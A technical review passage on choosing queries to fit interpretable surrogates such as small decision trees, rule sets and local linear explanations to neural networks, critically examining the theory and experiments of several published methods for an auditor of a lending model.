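Another approach is to let the surrogate decline to answer. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy charge slightly less for declining than for a random guess, for example 0.49 of an error where a guess costs 0.5. In the example of the two trees, the surrogate could then mark the whole group "no clear pattern" without spending 1,700 queries on a nearly even split. With this option, the number of labels is of order

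$$\frac{d\,\theta}{\gamma^2}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{d}{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\delta}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, here 0.01. For a threshold, this grows only with the squared logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, even when no threshold fits. But $1/\gamma^2$ is already 10,000, so the method pays off only when the auditor wants an $\epsilon$ well below $\gamma$. Without the option to decline, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that exponential savings for every distribution require, among other things, that any two surrogates differ on only a limited number of inputs. Thresholds on a continuous range don't meet that condition, and neither do trees.

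*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) also uses abstention, and allows a misspecified model if the misspecification is no larger than the error the analyst will tolerate. A small tree that misses 10% of a network's answers would probably exceed that limit. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) weakens the assumption of a perfect model for convex model classes, in which the average of any two models is also in the class. Linear formulas over a fixed set of columns form a convex class, but not if they are limited to five terms, because the average of two such formulas may have ten. Trees of depth four don't form a convex class either, so the theorem doesn't cover surrogates that are kept readable by these limits.

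### Weighting queries to remove selection bias

Bisection failed on the two intervals because its queries did not represent the inputs. As with a leaf that receives too many queries, the auditor can correct for this with weights, here the inverse of each input's probability of selection. In the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program looks at random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and queries $x_t$ with probability $p_t$. Let $Q_t$ be 1 if it queries $x_t$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated error of a surrogate $h$ is

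$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\mathbb{1}[\,h(x_t) \ne f(x_t)\,]$$

where the last term is 1 when surrogate and network differ and 0 when they agree. Since $Q_t/p_t$ averages 1, the estimate is correct on average, however the program chooses $p_t$ from the earlier answers.

Suppose the auditor looks at 1,000 inputs on the network with two intervals, queries everything between 0.4 and 0.5, and queries other inputs with probability 0.1. This gives about 190 answers, of which 100 come from the narrow range. On average, the two thresholds then compare as follows:

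| Threshold | Errors among the 190 answers | Errors after weighting, per 1,000 inputs | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 35 | 350 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 100 | 10% |

Without weights, a program that minimises errors would choose 0.45. With weights, it chooses 0.9.

The correction makes the estimates more variable. Each error of the 0.45 threshold now counts ten times, so a few more or fewer errors by chance can change the estimate considerably. The estimate's standard error is about 5.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the same number of random queries. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every selection probability is at least $p_{\min}$, the weighted method converges to the best surrogate and needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as random querying, which is 200 times as many when $p_{\min} = 0.1$.

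They therefore make $p_t$ roughly proportional to how widely the surviving candidates' losses vary on $x_t$. This never requires many more labels than random querying. In a simpler version, they trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of a set of handwritten digits and used the trees' disagreement to set $p_t$ between 0.1 and 1. The final tree used 65.6% of the labels and did as well as one trained on all of them.

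Weights can't correct for a rule that never queries some inputs. Bisection from 0.5 has no chance of querying 0.7, and a loop that always takes the most uncertain applicants has no chance of picking the others. To use weights, the auditor has to choose queries partly at random, for instance by drawing one in ten randomly from the pool.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for a pool from which the program picks each input at most once. For a pool of $N$ inputs and a total of $M$ queries, the weight of query number $m$ is

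$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the program picked that input from those remaining. If it picks uniformly, every weight is 1. If the auditor makes 1,000 queries from a pool of 50,000, an applicant with twice the uniform chance of selection gets a weight of about one half. If the auditor queries the whole pool, every weight is again 1, because nothing is left out.

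Farquhar and colleagues also found that removing the bias does not always help. A large neural network trained on few labels overfits them, so its error on them is lower than elsewhere. Choosing difficult inputs raises the training error, so the two biases can partly cancel. A model with few parameters overfits much less, which leaves less for the selection bias to cancel and makes the correction more likely to help. A tree of depth four fitted to several thousand answers is much closer to this case.

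The bias is harmless in the long run when some surrogate matches the network exactly, because the answer to any query then rules out only wrong candidates. The bias can also help when later inputs resemble the queries more than the original inputs, as in the shift to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. An auditor who knows about such a shift beforehand can choose weights that match the new distribution instead of relying on luck. In that example, answers outside the new range would get a weight of zero, and the program would choose 0.45.

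## Experiments with trees, rule sets and other whole-model surrogates

In theory, active querying could save some queries when the surrogate is a small tree, but the theory doesn't predict how many a given rule will save on a given network. Several groups have run experiments on this. The meaning of their results depends mainly on the control, which is the surrogate they compared with the actively fitted one.

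### Label volume and label choice

Suppose the auditor fits three trees of depth four. The first uses the 10,000 relabelled applications, the second uses those plus 5,000 random queries, and the third uses those plus 5,000 active queries. Write $F_{\text{train}}$, $F_{\text{random}}$ and $F_{\text{active}}$ for their fidelities. Then

$$F_{\text{active}} - F_{\text{train}} = (F_{\text{random}} - F_{\text{train}}) + (F_{\text{active}} - F_{\text{random}})$$

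The first bracket is the gain from using more labels, and the second is the gain from choosing the queries. If the three trees have fidelities of 88%, 90.5% and 91%, an auditor who compares only the first and third will see a gain of three percentage points, of which choosing the queries contributed half a point.

An auditor can still use an experiment without the second tree to decide whether to query beyond the training set, but not to decide whether to write a program that chooses queries or to draw more of them at random.

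### Trees that draw new queries at every node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, used the relabelled training set as their control. Their method first fits a distribution $P$ to the training inputs. $P$ is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and the columns are independent within each cluster. The program then grows a tree from the top:

1. For each new leaf, draw $n$ inputs from the part of $P$ that reaches the leaf, and query the network on all of them.
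2. Use the answers to find the question that would most reduce the leaf's impurity, which is the chance that two random inputs in the leaf get different answers.
3. Split the leaf with the largest reduction, after weighting each leaf by its share of $P$.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches its size limit.

The leaf's questions confine each column to a range. To draw an input from the leaf, the program first picks cluster $j$ with a probability proportional to

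$$w_j \prod_i q_{ij}$$

Here $w_j$ is the cluster's share of $P$, and $q_{ij}$ is the area under the cluster's bell curve for column $i$ within the leaf's range. The program then draws a value for each column from its bell curve, cut off at the ends of the leaf's range.

Bastani and colleagues call this active sampling. Earlier answers determine the regions, but the method samples inputs at random within each region and does not select those on which the tree is uncertain or wrong. Unlike ordinary random querying, it gives every node $n$ queries, however small the node's share of $P$.

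The control was a tree fitted to the relabelled training set by a standard program. Both trees were limited to 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves), the size of the auditor's tree. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a longer paper by the same group, adds five more neural networks. In the table, the wine result comes from the shorter paper and the rest from the longer one. The scores compare each tree with the network on test data. Higher F1 scores and lower mean squared errors are better.

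| Dataset | Rows | Measure | Relabelled training set | New queries at every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine origin | 178 | F1 | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | F1 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | 366 | F1 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F1 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | Squared error | 2.59 | 2.37 |
| Student grades | 382 | Squared error | 5.10 | 4.27 |

The new queries helped in every row, though some of the gains are tiny. Even if half of the 178 wines were in the test set, a difference of 0.008 would correspond to less than one wine. The wine row also combines five networks that had an F1 of at least 0.955 against the true labels with five that had at most 0.741. The extracted trees helped to explain this gap, because a column called "chlorides" appeared near the top of the trees almost only when the network was a poor one.

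These datasets are so small that the gains could easily come from having more labels, regardless of how the queries were chosen. If 70% of the prostate data are used for training, the eight lowest questions in a balanced tree of depth four are each chosen using only about eight or nine rows. Questions at that level in the lender's tree would have 1,250 applications each, so extra queries would probably help the auditor less.

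In the longer paper's main example, a random forest trained on 404 patients predicts diabetes, and $n = 1{,}000$. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a later version by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, gives pseudocode that draws a fresh sample of $n$ points for every node. With that procedure, a tree of 31 nodes takes about 31,000 queries, or about 77 times the number of training patients.

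The auditor could instead spend the same 31,000 queries on random draws from $P$ and fit an ordinary tree to them. Each answer counts at every level it passes through, so a balanced tree uses all 31,000 answers to choose the first question and 3,875 to choose each of the eight lowest questions. The node-by-node method uses only 1,000 for each question. It provides more answers per question only in regions that contain less than 1/31 of $P$, or about 3%. Those regions contribute little to fidelity, though an auditor might care about them for other reasons.

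Bastani and colleagues compared their method with a closer control, the born-again trees that Leo Breiman and Nong Shang devised in 1996, which drew new inputs from the same fitted distribution. Their own trees had higher fidelity at every size for both models tested, the diabetes forest and a controller that balances a pole on a cart, neither of which was a neural network. The born-again method also had fewer answers at the lower levels, because it drew inputs from the whole of $P$ and rejected those that did not reach the leaf. In principle, a program can avoid this handicap by checking whether an input reaches the leaf before querying the network, so that rejected inputs take computing time but use no queries.

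Bastani and colleagues also measured stability in this comparison. They extracted ten diabetes trees with each method and counted how often two trees split on the same column and threshold at the same position. With $n = 2{,}000$, the share was 52% for their node-by-node method and 22% for born-again trees. With $n = 20{,}000$, it was 67% and 25%. Even at the larger $n$, two auditors who use the node-by-node method on the same model might see different splits at about a third of the positions.

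Their theorem is about volume too. As $n$ grows, the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, the one that the same question-by-question procedure would build with unlimited queries from $P$. Ordinary random querying from $P$ has the same limit, since every region with a nonzero share of $P$ eventually gets enough answers. The later version adds a bound for $d$ yes-or-no columns, under which a tree of depth $d+1$ matches any network exactly after a number of queries of order

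$$\Delta^{-2}\, 2^{d+3} \log d \,\log(1/\delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best choice at any node and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. But there are only $2^d$ possible inputs. With 20 columns that is about one million, while $2^{d+3}$ is already 8.4 million, so the auditor could simply query every input.

### Stability without active querying

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that individual trees are sensitive to the data used to fit them. This sensitivity affects comparisons of querying rules as well as explanations. If two random samples of the same size give trees with fidelities of 89% and 91%, a single active run that reaches 91% is no evidence that the active rule beats random sampling.

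Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, reduce this variation with random queries alone. They note that a small error in the first question changes the region on which the second is based, so errors grow down the tree. At each node, their program repeats the whole search for a question several times, each time with fresh inputs from that node's region. It picks the column chosen most often, and then the most common threshold for that column.

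Suppose the program repeats the search for the first question in the auditor's tree 100 times, and the search selects debt 70 times and income 30 times. The program uses debt, and the auditor also learns that income was a serious alternative. With 1,000 queries per search, 100 searches per question and 15 questions, the whole tree takes 1.5 million queries. That is practical for an auditor inside the lending firm, but probably too expensive for one who pays for each answer.

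Lu and Lee prove that each question in the tree converges to the best one if the inputs are uniformly random, the search is greedy and there is a single best question. They expect uniform inputs to work well with fewer than 20 continuous columns and to become inefficient beyond that. Their guarantee applies to a tree fitted to uniform inputs, and a different tree may have higher fidelity on real applicants.

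Saadallah and Morik (2020), in *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models*, also concentrate on trees. They build the training set iteratively, using the opaque model's predictions to decide what to add, and report that the method is more robust than traditional ways of fitting surrogates on several real datasets. A traditional surrogate fitted to a fixed training set receives fewer predictions from the opaque model than one whose training set keeps growing, so an advantage over it reflects both the number of queries and how they were chosen.

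### Rule sets with the same number of added inputs

Lu and Ester included the control that separates the two. Their surrogate is a set of if-then rules that predicts yes when at least one rule applies and no otherwise. The program, called ADS, starts with an empty set and makes one small change at a time. It can add or remove a rule, or add, remove or alter a condition within a rule. Each candidate change $a$ has an estimated score $\hat{Q}_a$, which is fidelity minus a penalty for each rule, with upper and lower limits

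$$\hat{Q}_a \pm \beta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_0}{\rho_a}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ is the density of labelled inputs in the region that the changed rule covers, $\rho_0$ is the density of the original data over the whole input space, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the program is. The program compares the change that has the best estimate with the rival that has the highest upper limit. While their limits overlap, it creates one new input for each of the two rules, queries the network and updates the estimates.

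For example, suppose one change scores 0.85 and another 0.84, $\beta$ is 0.01, and both regions have the same density as the original data. The limits are 0.84 to 0.86 and 0.83 to 0.85, so the two ranges overlap. If the estimates stay the same, the ranges stop overlapping when both half-widths have fallen to 0.005, which takes four times the density. With 500 labelled inputs in each region, the program would need 1,500 new queries in each to decide between the changes.

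ADS creates inputs by taking labelled inputs that don't satisfy the rule and replacing the values in the rule's columns with random values that do. It then queries the created input that is farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. ADS therefore uses uncertainty about the score to choose a rule, and distance from labelled inputs to choose a query within that rule. It doesn't use the certainty of the surrogate's prediction for any particular input.

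Lu and Ester trained a five-layer network on the Adult census data, which has 48,842 rows, and held out 10% for testing. They fitted ADS in three ways: to the relabelled training set alone, to that set plus new inputs added beforehand, and with active querying. The second and third versions used the same number of new inputs. The last row of the table gives the number of rules multiplied by the average number of conditions.

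| | Training set only | Inputs added beforehand | Active querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Recall | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| Precision | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Rules | 29 | 28 | 24 |
| Conditions per rule | 2.413 | 2.928 | 4.375 |
| Total conditions | 70 | 82 | 105 |

Active querying raised fidelity by 0.013, of which 0.011 (about 85%) came from adding inputs and 0.002 from choosing them. It raised F1 by 0.051, of which 0.045 (88%) came from adding inputs.

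The gain from choice, 0.002, is about ten of the roughly 4,884 test rows. It would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only if the two rule sets disagreed on no more than about 26 rows. They probably disagree on far more, since each differs from the network on about 500. The gain from volume is about 54 rows, which exceeds the margin if the rule sets disagree on fewer than about 760. The gain from volume is therefore probably real, but the gain from choice could easily be due to chance. Lu and Ester don't report the spread across runs, and ADS adds further variation by making some of its changes at random.

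Active querying produced fewer but longer rules. Its 24 rules contain 105 conditions, compared with 82 in the version with inputs added beforehand. A reader might prefer either set, and the 23 extra conditions might account for the slightly higher fidelity. An experiment would have to limit both the number of rules and their length to exclude that explanation.

The two versions also generated new inputs differently. The inputs added beforehand were sampled from an estimate of the data distribution, whereas ADS altered existing inputs. When Lu and Ester developed ADS, they found that altering inputs worked better than sampling from such an estimate. The difference of 0.002 may therefore reflect more realistic inputs rather than better choices. Having ADS alter inputs at random, without regard to which rules were in contention, would have separated these explanations.

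Lu and Ester concluded that active querying improves a surrogate more than enlarging the dataset beforehand, which generally helped other models only slightly. The same added inputs raised fidelity by 0.001 for a standard tree and 0.014 for a different kind of rule set, with other models in between. But ADS itself gained 0.011 from these inputs, so most of the improvement in the case they studied did not need active querying. The standard tree had no tight size limit and grew from 4,406 rules to 7,741 with the new inputs.

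On the same network, they also tested Bastani and colleagues' tree method, limited to 24 rules. Its fidelity was 0.829, below the 0.884 that ADS achieved without any new queries. The reported precision and recall imply that the network predicts yes for about 21% of the test rows, so an empty rule set would score about 0.79. For this network, the choice of surrogate and fitting program mattered much more than the choice of queries.

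Lu and Ester acknowledge that the created inputs bias the fidelity estimate. ADS computes fidelity on original and created inputs together, so regions where it was uncertain count too heavily. Weighting the inputs, as for an over-queried leaf, would reduce this bias.

### Learning where the surrogate is wrong

*AID* (2021) presents a method for a hospital that wants to imitate a diagnostic network hosted on another company's server. The surrogate is a logistic regression that can use only a limited number of columns for each disease. A learned function also reweights the columns for each patient, which makes the surrogate harder to read than an ordinary linear formula.

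The method aims its queries at patients for whom the two models' probabilities differ widely. If $p_g(x)$ and $p_f(x)$ are the surrogate's and the network's probabilities for one disease, the target is the region

$$H = \{x : \mathrm{KL}\big(p_g(x)\,\|\,p_f(x)\big) > \zeta\}$$

where $\zeta$ is a threshold. *AID*'s argument against uncertainty sampling is that the surrogate's own uncertainty can't reliably identify these patients. In the lender's case, suppose the surrogate gives one applicant a refusal probability of 0.50 and the network gives 0.52. For another applicant, the surrogate gives 0.02 and the network 0.90. Uncertainty sampling prefers the first applicant, where the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The second has a divergence of about 2.2 nats, but the surrogate is too confident for uncertainty sampling to pick that applicant.

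Computing the divergence for a patient requires querying the network, which the hospital is trying to do sparingly. *AID* therefore trains a separate classifier on the patients already queried, each labelled as inside or outside $H$, to predict which of the other patients are inside. The program queries some of those, refits the surrogate and trains a new classifier, since refitting changes the region. This method tries to map the whole region, whereas Kuttichira and colleagues' search for the largest gap looks for a single worst input.

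The classifier has two weaknesses. First, it learns from cases the surrogate has already been fitted to. A flexible surrogate may match the network closely on those cases while missing others, which would leave the classifier few examples of disagreement to learn from. A small tree is less prone to this because it can't fit every answer. Second, with any surrogate, the classifier has no evidence that the models disagree about the young applicants with guarantors if no query has included them. Reserving some queries for random draws would help with both.

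*AID* also has a theorem comparing the active method with random querying. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest difference between the network's two class probabilities on any input, and let $\epsilon$ measure how badly the surrogate fits the answers. For the same limit on disagreement, $\frac{\epsilon}{3}(1 + 1/\gamma^2)$, the two methods need

$$k_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{2\gamma^4}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}, \qquad k_{\text{active}} = \frac{r}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2r}{\delta}, \qquad r = \frac{\ln\!\big[\frac{\epsilon}{3\gamma^2}(1+\gamma^2)\big]}{\ln\!\big[\frac{\epsilon}{3\gamma^2}(1+\gamma)\big]}$$

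With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.003$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on disagreement is 10.1%. Random querying needs about 18,400 queries and the active method about 190.

Nearly all of this difference comes from how the theorem sets the target. The same argument, applied to random querying, guarantees disagreement of at most 11% after 184 queries. The other 18,000 or so lower that limit from 11% to 10.1%. In this example $r$ is 1.04, so the active method gets its guarantee from barely more than one round of queries. Since the first round is random, the theorem gives little evidence about the value of choosing queries.

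Its assumptions are also demanding:

- The program can draw inputs from the true region $H$, whereas in practice it has only the classifier's guess.
- Each new region lies entirely inside the previous one, so refitting never creates a new disagreement.
- The fitting error $\epsilon$ is no larger than the smallest probability that the network gives to either class on the queried inputs, which a misspecified surrogate will often violate.
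- No input has probabilities too close to one half. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the lender's network could never return a refusal probability between 0.45 and 0.55.

The proof also treats the surrogate as if it had been fixed before the queries were drawn, which ignores overfitting.

The experiments used three artificial datasets and MIMIC-III, which had 46,433 hospital records with 1,000 medical codes and 11 outcomes. On the artificial datasets, *AID*'s surrogates agreed with the networks on 66% to 89% of test inputs, while the best of the alternatives (LIME, SHAP, L2X and Anchor) agreed on 60% to 73%. On the hospital data, *AID*'s surrogates agreed on 92.9% and the best alternative on 92.6%. The alternatives explain individual predictions, so these results compare different kinds of surrogate.

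*AID* compares active and random querying with the same surrogate and the same budget, up to 5,000 queries. The curves cover six of the hospital outcomes, and active querying is generally more accurate and more stable. They show ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The curves measure agreement with the true outcomes rather than with the network's answers, since the network itself scores 0.793 and would score 1 against its own answers.

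The curves are good evidence that active querying produced a better predictor of illness for this type of surrogate. But a surrogate could rank patients as well as the network does and still make different mistakes. Plotting the same two surrogates' agreement with the network would have shown whether active querying also produced a better imitation of it.

### Active rules compared with each other

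Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu measured fidelity directly, but all three methods they compared were active. The first is query-by-bagging. The second adds their preference for inputs that clearly belong to one leaf of the current tree, and the third keeps that preference but measures uncertainty with a support vector machine.

The leaf preference works as follows. If $\mu_\alpha$ is the typical labelled input in leaf $\alpha$ and $d$ is a distance, the program scores candidate $x$ by

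$$\phi^*(x) = \max_\alpha \frac{\exp(-b\,d(x,\mu_\alpha))}{\sum_j \exp(-b\,d(x,\mu_j))}$$

With $b = 0$, every leaf is equally likely, so all candidates get the same score. As $b$ grows, the score approaches 1 for any candidate that is closer to one leaf's typical input than to the others. For example, if there are two leaves and an applicant is at distance 1 from one's typical input and 3 from the other's, the score with $b = 1$ is 0.88. An applicant equally far from both scores 0.5.

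Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, with ten runs each. The networks had one hidden layer of ten units. The table gives the average number of leaves and the fidelity for these networks, with the spread across runs.

| Dataset | Query-by-bagging | Bagging with leaf preference | Support vector machine with leaf preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 5.8 leaves, 91.7% ± 3.0 | 5.6 leaves, 90.3% ± 3.6 | 4.1 leaves, 90.8% ± 1.4 |
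| Fetal heart recordings | 5.4 leaves, 92.5% ± 3.0 | 4.9 leaves, 92.9% ± 3.2 | 4.6 leaves, 91.1% ± 1.1 |
| Phishing websites | 7.7 leaves, 92.3% ± 2.3 | 8.1 leaves, 92.2% ± 1.5 | 7.5 leaves, 93.3% ± 1.0 |
| Smartphone activity | 10.2 leaves, 78.8% ± 2.2 | 8.9 leaves, 78.4% ± 3.1 | 10.0 leaves, 76.6% ± 1.3 |

No method is best throughout. If the spreads are standard deviations, the first and third methods differ by more than two standard errors only on the smartphone data, where query-by-bagging did better. The support vector machine gave smaller trees on all four datasets, by 1.7 leaves on the banknotes but only 0.2 on two of the others. Its clearest benefit was consistency, which was one of the reasons for using it. Its fidelity varied only about half as much between runs as query-by-bagging's.

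These trees are very small, partly because the query budgets were small. On the banknote data, 10% of the training set is about 68 queries. The smartphone data have 562 columns and six classes, and about 257 queries produced trees of around ten leaves with fidelity below 80%. An auditor who can make thousands of queries is in a very different position.

The pools were also small. Zhou and colleagues set aside half of the banknote data for querying and testing, and used a fifth of that half, about 137 inputs, as the pool. The program queried 68 of them, or half the pool, and the proportion was about the same on the other three datasets. Two methods that each select half of a pool at random will share half of their queries on average, so there was a limit to how different the trees could be, even with very different rules. A pool of 50,000 applications would give each rule many more inputs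 to choose from, which could widen the measured difference between good and bad rules.

Zhou and colleagues use only active baselines because, they state, these are "significantly better than random sampling", but they show no results for random querying. If they are right, all three methods outperform random querying by an unknown amount.

### Isolating the effect of choice

*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) studies how to choose queries when the opaque model is itself a decision tree rather than a neural network. The method represents every possible tree of a given depth as a solution to one logical formula, and uses counts of the remaining solutions to guide its queries. It can also check whether the remaining candidates all compute the same function. This suits an auditor who knows that a lender uses a small tree, but it only works if one of the candidate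 trees can match the model exactly.

To isolate the effect of choosing queries for a real network, the active and random programs should have equal query budgets, draw from the same pool or generator, and fit trees with the same size limit. If the active program selects from 50,000 applications, the random one should draw from those applications too. Otherwise, a difference in how realistic the inputs are can look like a benefit of choosing, as with the rule sets on the census data.

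Detecting a small difference in fidelity takes a large test set. Suppose the two trees disagree with each other on 5% of applicants and the auditor wants to detect a difference in fidelity of 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$, so it takes about 50,000 test queries to bring two standard errors down to 0.2 points. An auditor inside the firm can run that many in seconds. For an outside auditor, the test would use more queries than most of the fits.

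The auditor also has to repeat the whole procedure, because a tree's fidelity depends on the seed set and the sample. If fidelity has a standard deviation of three percentage points between runs, as in several of Zhou and colleagues' results, an auditor who runs each method ten times can detect only differences of about 2.7 points or more. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 72 runs of each method. Giving both methods the same seed set in each run should reduce this number, because part of the variation then cancels out.

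Comparing active and random querying at a single number of queries can also mislead. With few queries, the committee may be too inaccurate to choose well, and with very many, both trees will be about as faithful as trees of their form can be. The auditor could therefore plot fidelity against the number of queries and see how many random queries are needed to match a given number of active ones. If 6,000 random queries do as well as 5,000 active ones, active querying saves 1,000 queries. That would matter to someone using a slow hosted service, but inside the lending firm the network could answer the extra 1,000 in less time than it takes to refit a committee.

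## Experiments with local linear surrogates

An auditor explaining a single refusal needs a surrogate to match the network only on applicants similar to the refused one, and a linear formula may be enough. Many networks are nearly linear within a small region, so a simple surrogate is more likely to fit there than a small tree is to fit everywhere.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is the best-known method of this kind. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant, called perturbations, and queries the network on each. It then fits a linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant. If $z_i$ is a perturbation and $\phi$ the list of coefficients, LIME minimises

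$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - \phi^\top z_i\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/w^2}$$

where $D(z)$ is the distance from the applicant and $w$, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood. The coefficients are the explanation. One of them might mean that each extra 1,000 of debt raises the probability of default by 0.03. For an image, the columns record which segments of the picture are visible and which the program has blanked out. Ordinary LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations.

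### Choosing perturbations by predictive variance

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the coefficients as uncertain quantities and use that uncertainty to choose queries. Their method, BayesLIME, assumes that each answer equals $\phi^\top z$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2/\pi(z)$, so distant perturbations may fit less well. Before any queries, the coefficients have a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose the program has made $N$ queries. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one perturbation in each row, $\Pi$ the diagonal matrix of their weights and $y$ the list of answers. Then

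$$V = (Z^\top \Pi Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top \Pi\, y$$

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\Big[(y - Z\hat\phi)^\top \Pi\,(y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\Big]$$

The estimate $\hat\phi$ is the same as LIME's. The matrix $V$ shows how precisely the queries determine each coefficient, and $s^2$ measures how badly the formula fits the answers. For a new perturbation $z$, the variance of the predicted answer is

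$$\text{var}(z) = (z^\top V z + 1)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2}$$

The program then repeats a short loop, which Slack and colleagues call focused sampling:

1. Query a random seed set, 50 perturbations in their experiments, and fit the formula.
2. Generate a batch of candidate perturbations and compute the variance of each.
3. Draw ten candidates at random, each with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{var}(z)/\tau}$.
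4. Query the network on those ten, refit, and return to step 2 until the coefficients are precise enough.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours uncertain candidates. If two candidates have variances of 0.010 and 0.014 and $\tau$ is 1, the second is only 0.4% more likely to be drawn, so the querying is practically random. With $\tau = 0.001$, the second is about 55 times as likely to be drawn as the first.

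BayesLIME can also estimate how many more random queries the auditor needs. If the seed set has $S$ perturbations with an average weight of $\bar\pi$, the estimate is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/q)^2} - S$$

Here $h$ is the margin of error the auditor will accept on each coefficient, and $q$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 200 seed queries, $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $h = 0.02$, the total is about 768 queries, so the auditor needs 568 more. Halving the margin quadruples the total. For images of handwritten digits, Slack and colleagues got estimates ranging from 200 to 20,000 queries, depending on the image and the precision they asked for. An auditor could use the estimate to plan how many queries to run on a slow network, even without choosing which ones.

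### What the variance cannot detect

The network's outputs enter the variance formula only through $s^2$, which multiplies every candidate's score by the same amount. The ranking of the candidates therefore depends only on $z^\top V z$, where $V$ is computed from the positions and weights of the earlier queries, without the network's outputs. The outputs can change how strongly the random draw favours high-ranked candidates and when the program stops, but not the ranking.

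BayesLIME is therefore closer to classical experimental design, in which the experimenter plans the measurements beforehand, than to querying that adapts to the network's outputs. A practical advantage is that a program always taking the top-ranked candidates could plan all its queries in advance and send them to a hosted service in one batch.

The drawback appears when the network is not linear. Suppose the auditor varies one applicant's debt by up to 10,000 in either direction. The network predicts a default probability of 0.20 at the current debt and at any lower debt, and the probability rises linearly to 0.80 as debt increases by 10,000. For a surrogate with one slope and an intercept, the variance is always highest at an end of the range, so if all perturbations have equal weight, a program that always picks the candidate with the highest variance will query only the two ends.

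The fitted line then passes through 0.20 at one end and 0.80 at the other, so it matches every answer. But it predicts 0.50 for the applicant's actual debt, where the network gives 0.20. Over the whole range its $R^2$ is 0.2. A line fitted to many random queries has the same slope but lies 0.15 lower, and its $R^2$ is 0.8. BayesLIME's random seed set and random draws would make the real effect milder, but the formula does not direct queries to the bend. Like committee disagreement, the rule addresses only variance, not the bias that comes from fitting a straight line. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling introduces some bias, which weights based on selection probabilities could reduce.

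### The speed test

Slack and colleagues report that focused sampling produced explanations up to twice as fast as random perturbations. They tested it on VGG16, an image-recognition network, with 100 photographs of French bulldogs, each divided into 20 segments. They ran each method for ten seconds per image and tracked the quality of the explanation. Quality levelled off within a few seconds with focused sampling, but took nearly ten with random sampling. Focused sampling also did better when they plotted quality against the number of queries.

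"Converged" here meant that the quality score had stopped rising. The score is $P(\epsilon = 0)$, the height at zero of the estimated distribution of the surrogate's error. After a few dozen queries it is close to $0.4/s$, so it mostly measures how well the surrogate fits the perturbations it was fitted to. The two methods used different perturbations, so they were scored on different inputs. Also, in calculating $s^2$, the weighted errors are divided by the number of queries instead of by their total weight. A method that queries more distant perturbations, which have small weights, can therefore get a better score without fitting the network any better. Measuring both surrogates on the same fresh set of perturbations would have avoided both problems.

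Choosing perturbations may also help little in this setting once the program has made many queries. If each of the 20 segments is visible at random half the time and all weights are equal, $V$ settles into a regular pattern, and the highest possible value of $z^\top V z$ is only about 5% above the average. A larger saving would have to come from the early queries, when chance leaves some segments poorly covered, or from unequal weights.

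The method's error margins are more convincing. With 100 perturbations, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the coefficient computed from 10,000 perturbations 94.8% to 97.2% of the time on four datasets. That is the coefficient LIME would eventually converge to, which can differ from the network's own slope. In the example of the bend, BayesLIME could give a very narrow interval around the slope of 0.3, although the network's slope is 0 on one side of the applicant and 0.6 on the other.

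### Stable explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is stable if the method gives nearly the same one when the auditor repeats the run or slightly changes the applicant's data. It is faithful if the surrogate's predictions match the network's near that applicant. Most researchers measure stability by comparing the five most important columns in two explanations using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of columns in both lists divided by the number in either. If the lists share four columns, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. A high similarity doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a program that always named the same five columns would score 1 without querying the network.

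*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measured stability and fidelity for three kinds of neural network on six datasets, 18 networks in all. Stability was measured by comparing each input with a slightly altered copy, and fidelity by $R^2$ on perturbations. Some results show how far the two can diverge. CALIME, one of the methods in the table, generates perturbations that preserve estimated causal links between columns.

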